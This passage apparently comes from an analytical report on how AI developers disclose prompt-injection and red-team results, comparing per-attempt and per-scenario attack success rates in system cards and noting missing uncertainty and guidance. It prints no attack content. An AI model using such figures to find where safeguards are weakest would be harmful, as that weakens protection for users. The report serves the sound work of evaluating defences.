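Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that, with the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, each with ten attempts. If the scenarios are treated as independent, the upper bound on the share of such scenarios in which an attack would succeed is about 2.3%. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give 0.23%, which is ten times too optimistic if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

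Without safeguards and with extended thinking, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded was nearly the same, at 11 of 129 for Opus 5 and 9 of 129 for Sonnet 5. Anthropic publishes both figures along with the attempt budgets, so readers can see that the gap between the models depends on whether they count attempts or scenarios.

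The card also discloses that a program determines whether attacks in the browser test succeed by checking what happened in the simulated environment. For the fixed set of 1,130 attacks, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The card warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. The card has no results from a live bug bounty against Opus 5, which was still in preparation.

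Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Each section states which one Anthropic tested, which matters because their attack success rates could differ greatly. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and generally took figures for other developers' models from their published results or public leaderboards. Doing this for red-team scores would mix results obtained with different judges and attempt budgets. Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove a developer's conflict of interest in testing its own model, and recommends independent evaluation.

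Other developers have disclosed different kinds of information. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 testers for GPT-5, roughly 12 hours each. Its later system card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt-injection scores but didn't show how attack success rates change with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its earlier models without publishing absolute attack success rates for each type of product. Even if all these statements are correct, readers can't use them to compare the models.

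In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. It came from Anthropic's card for Claude 2, which reported failures on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts with a failure but not the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience. None of the nine disclosures reported the correlation between related trials.

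Evaluation reports also often omit uncertainty from the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations with language-model judges typically report a single estimate without a confidence interval.

Official guidance doesn't yet fill these gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft, covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST says it expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing.
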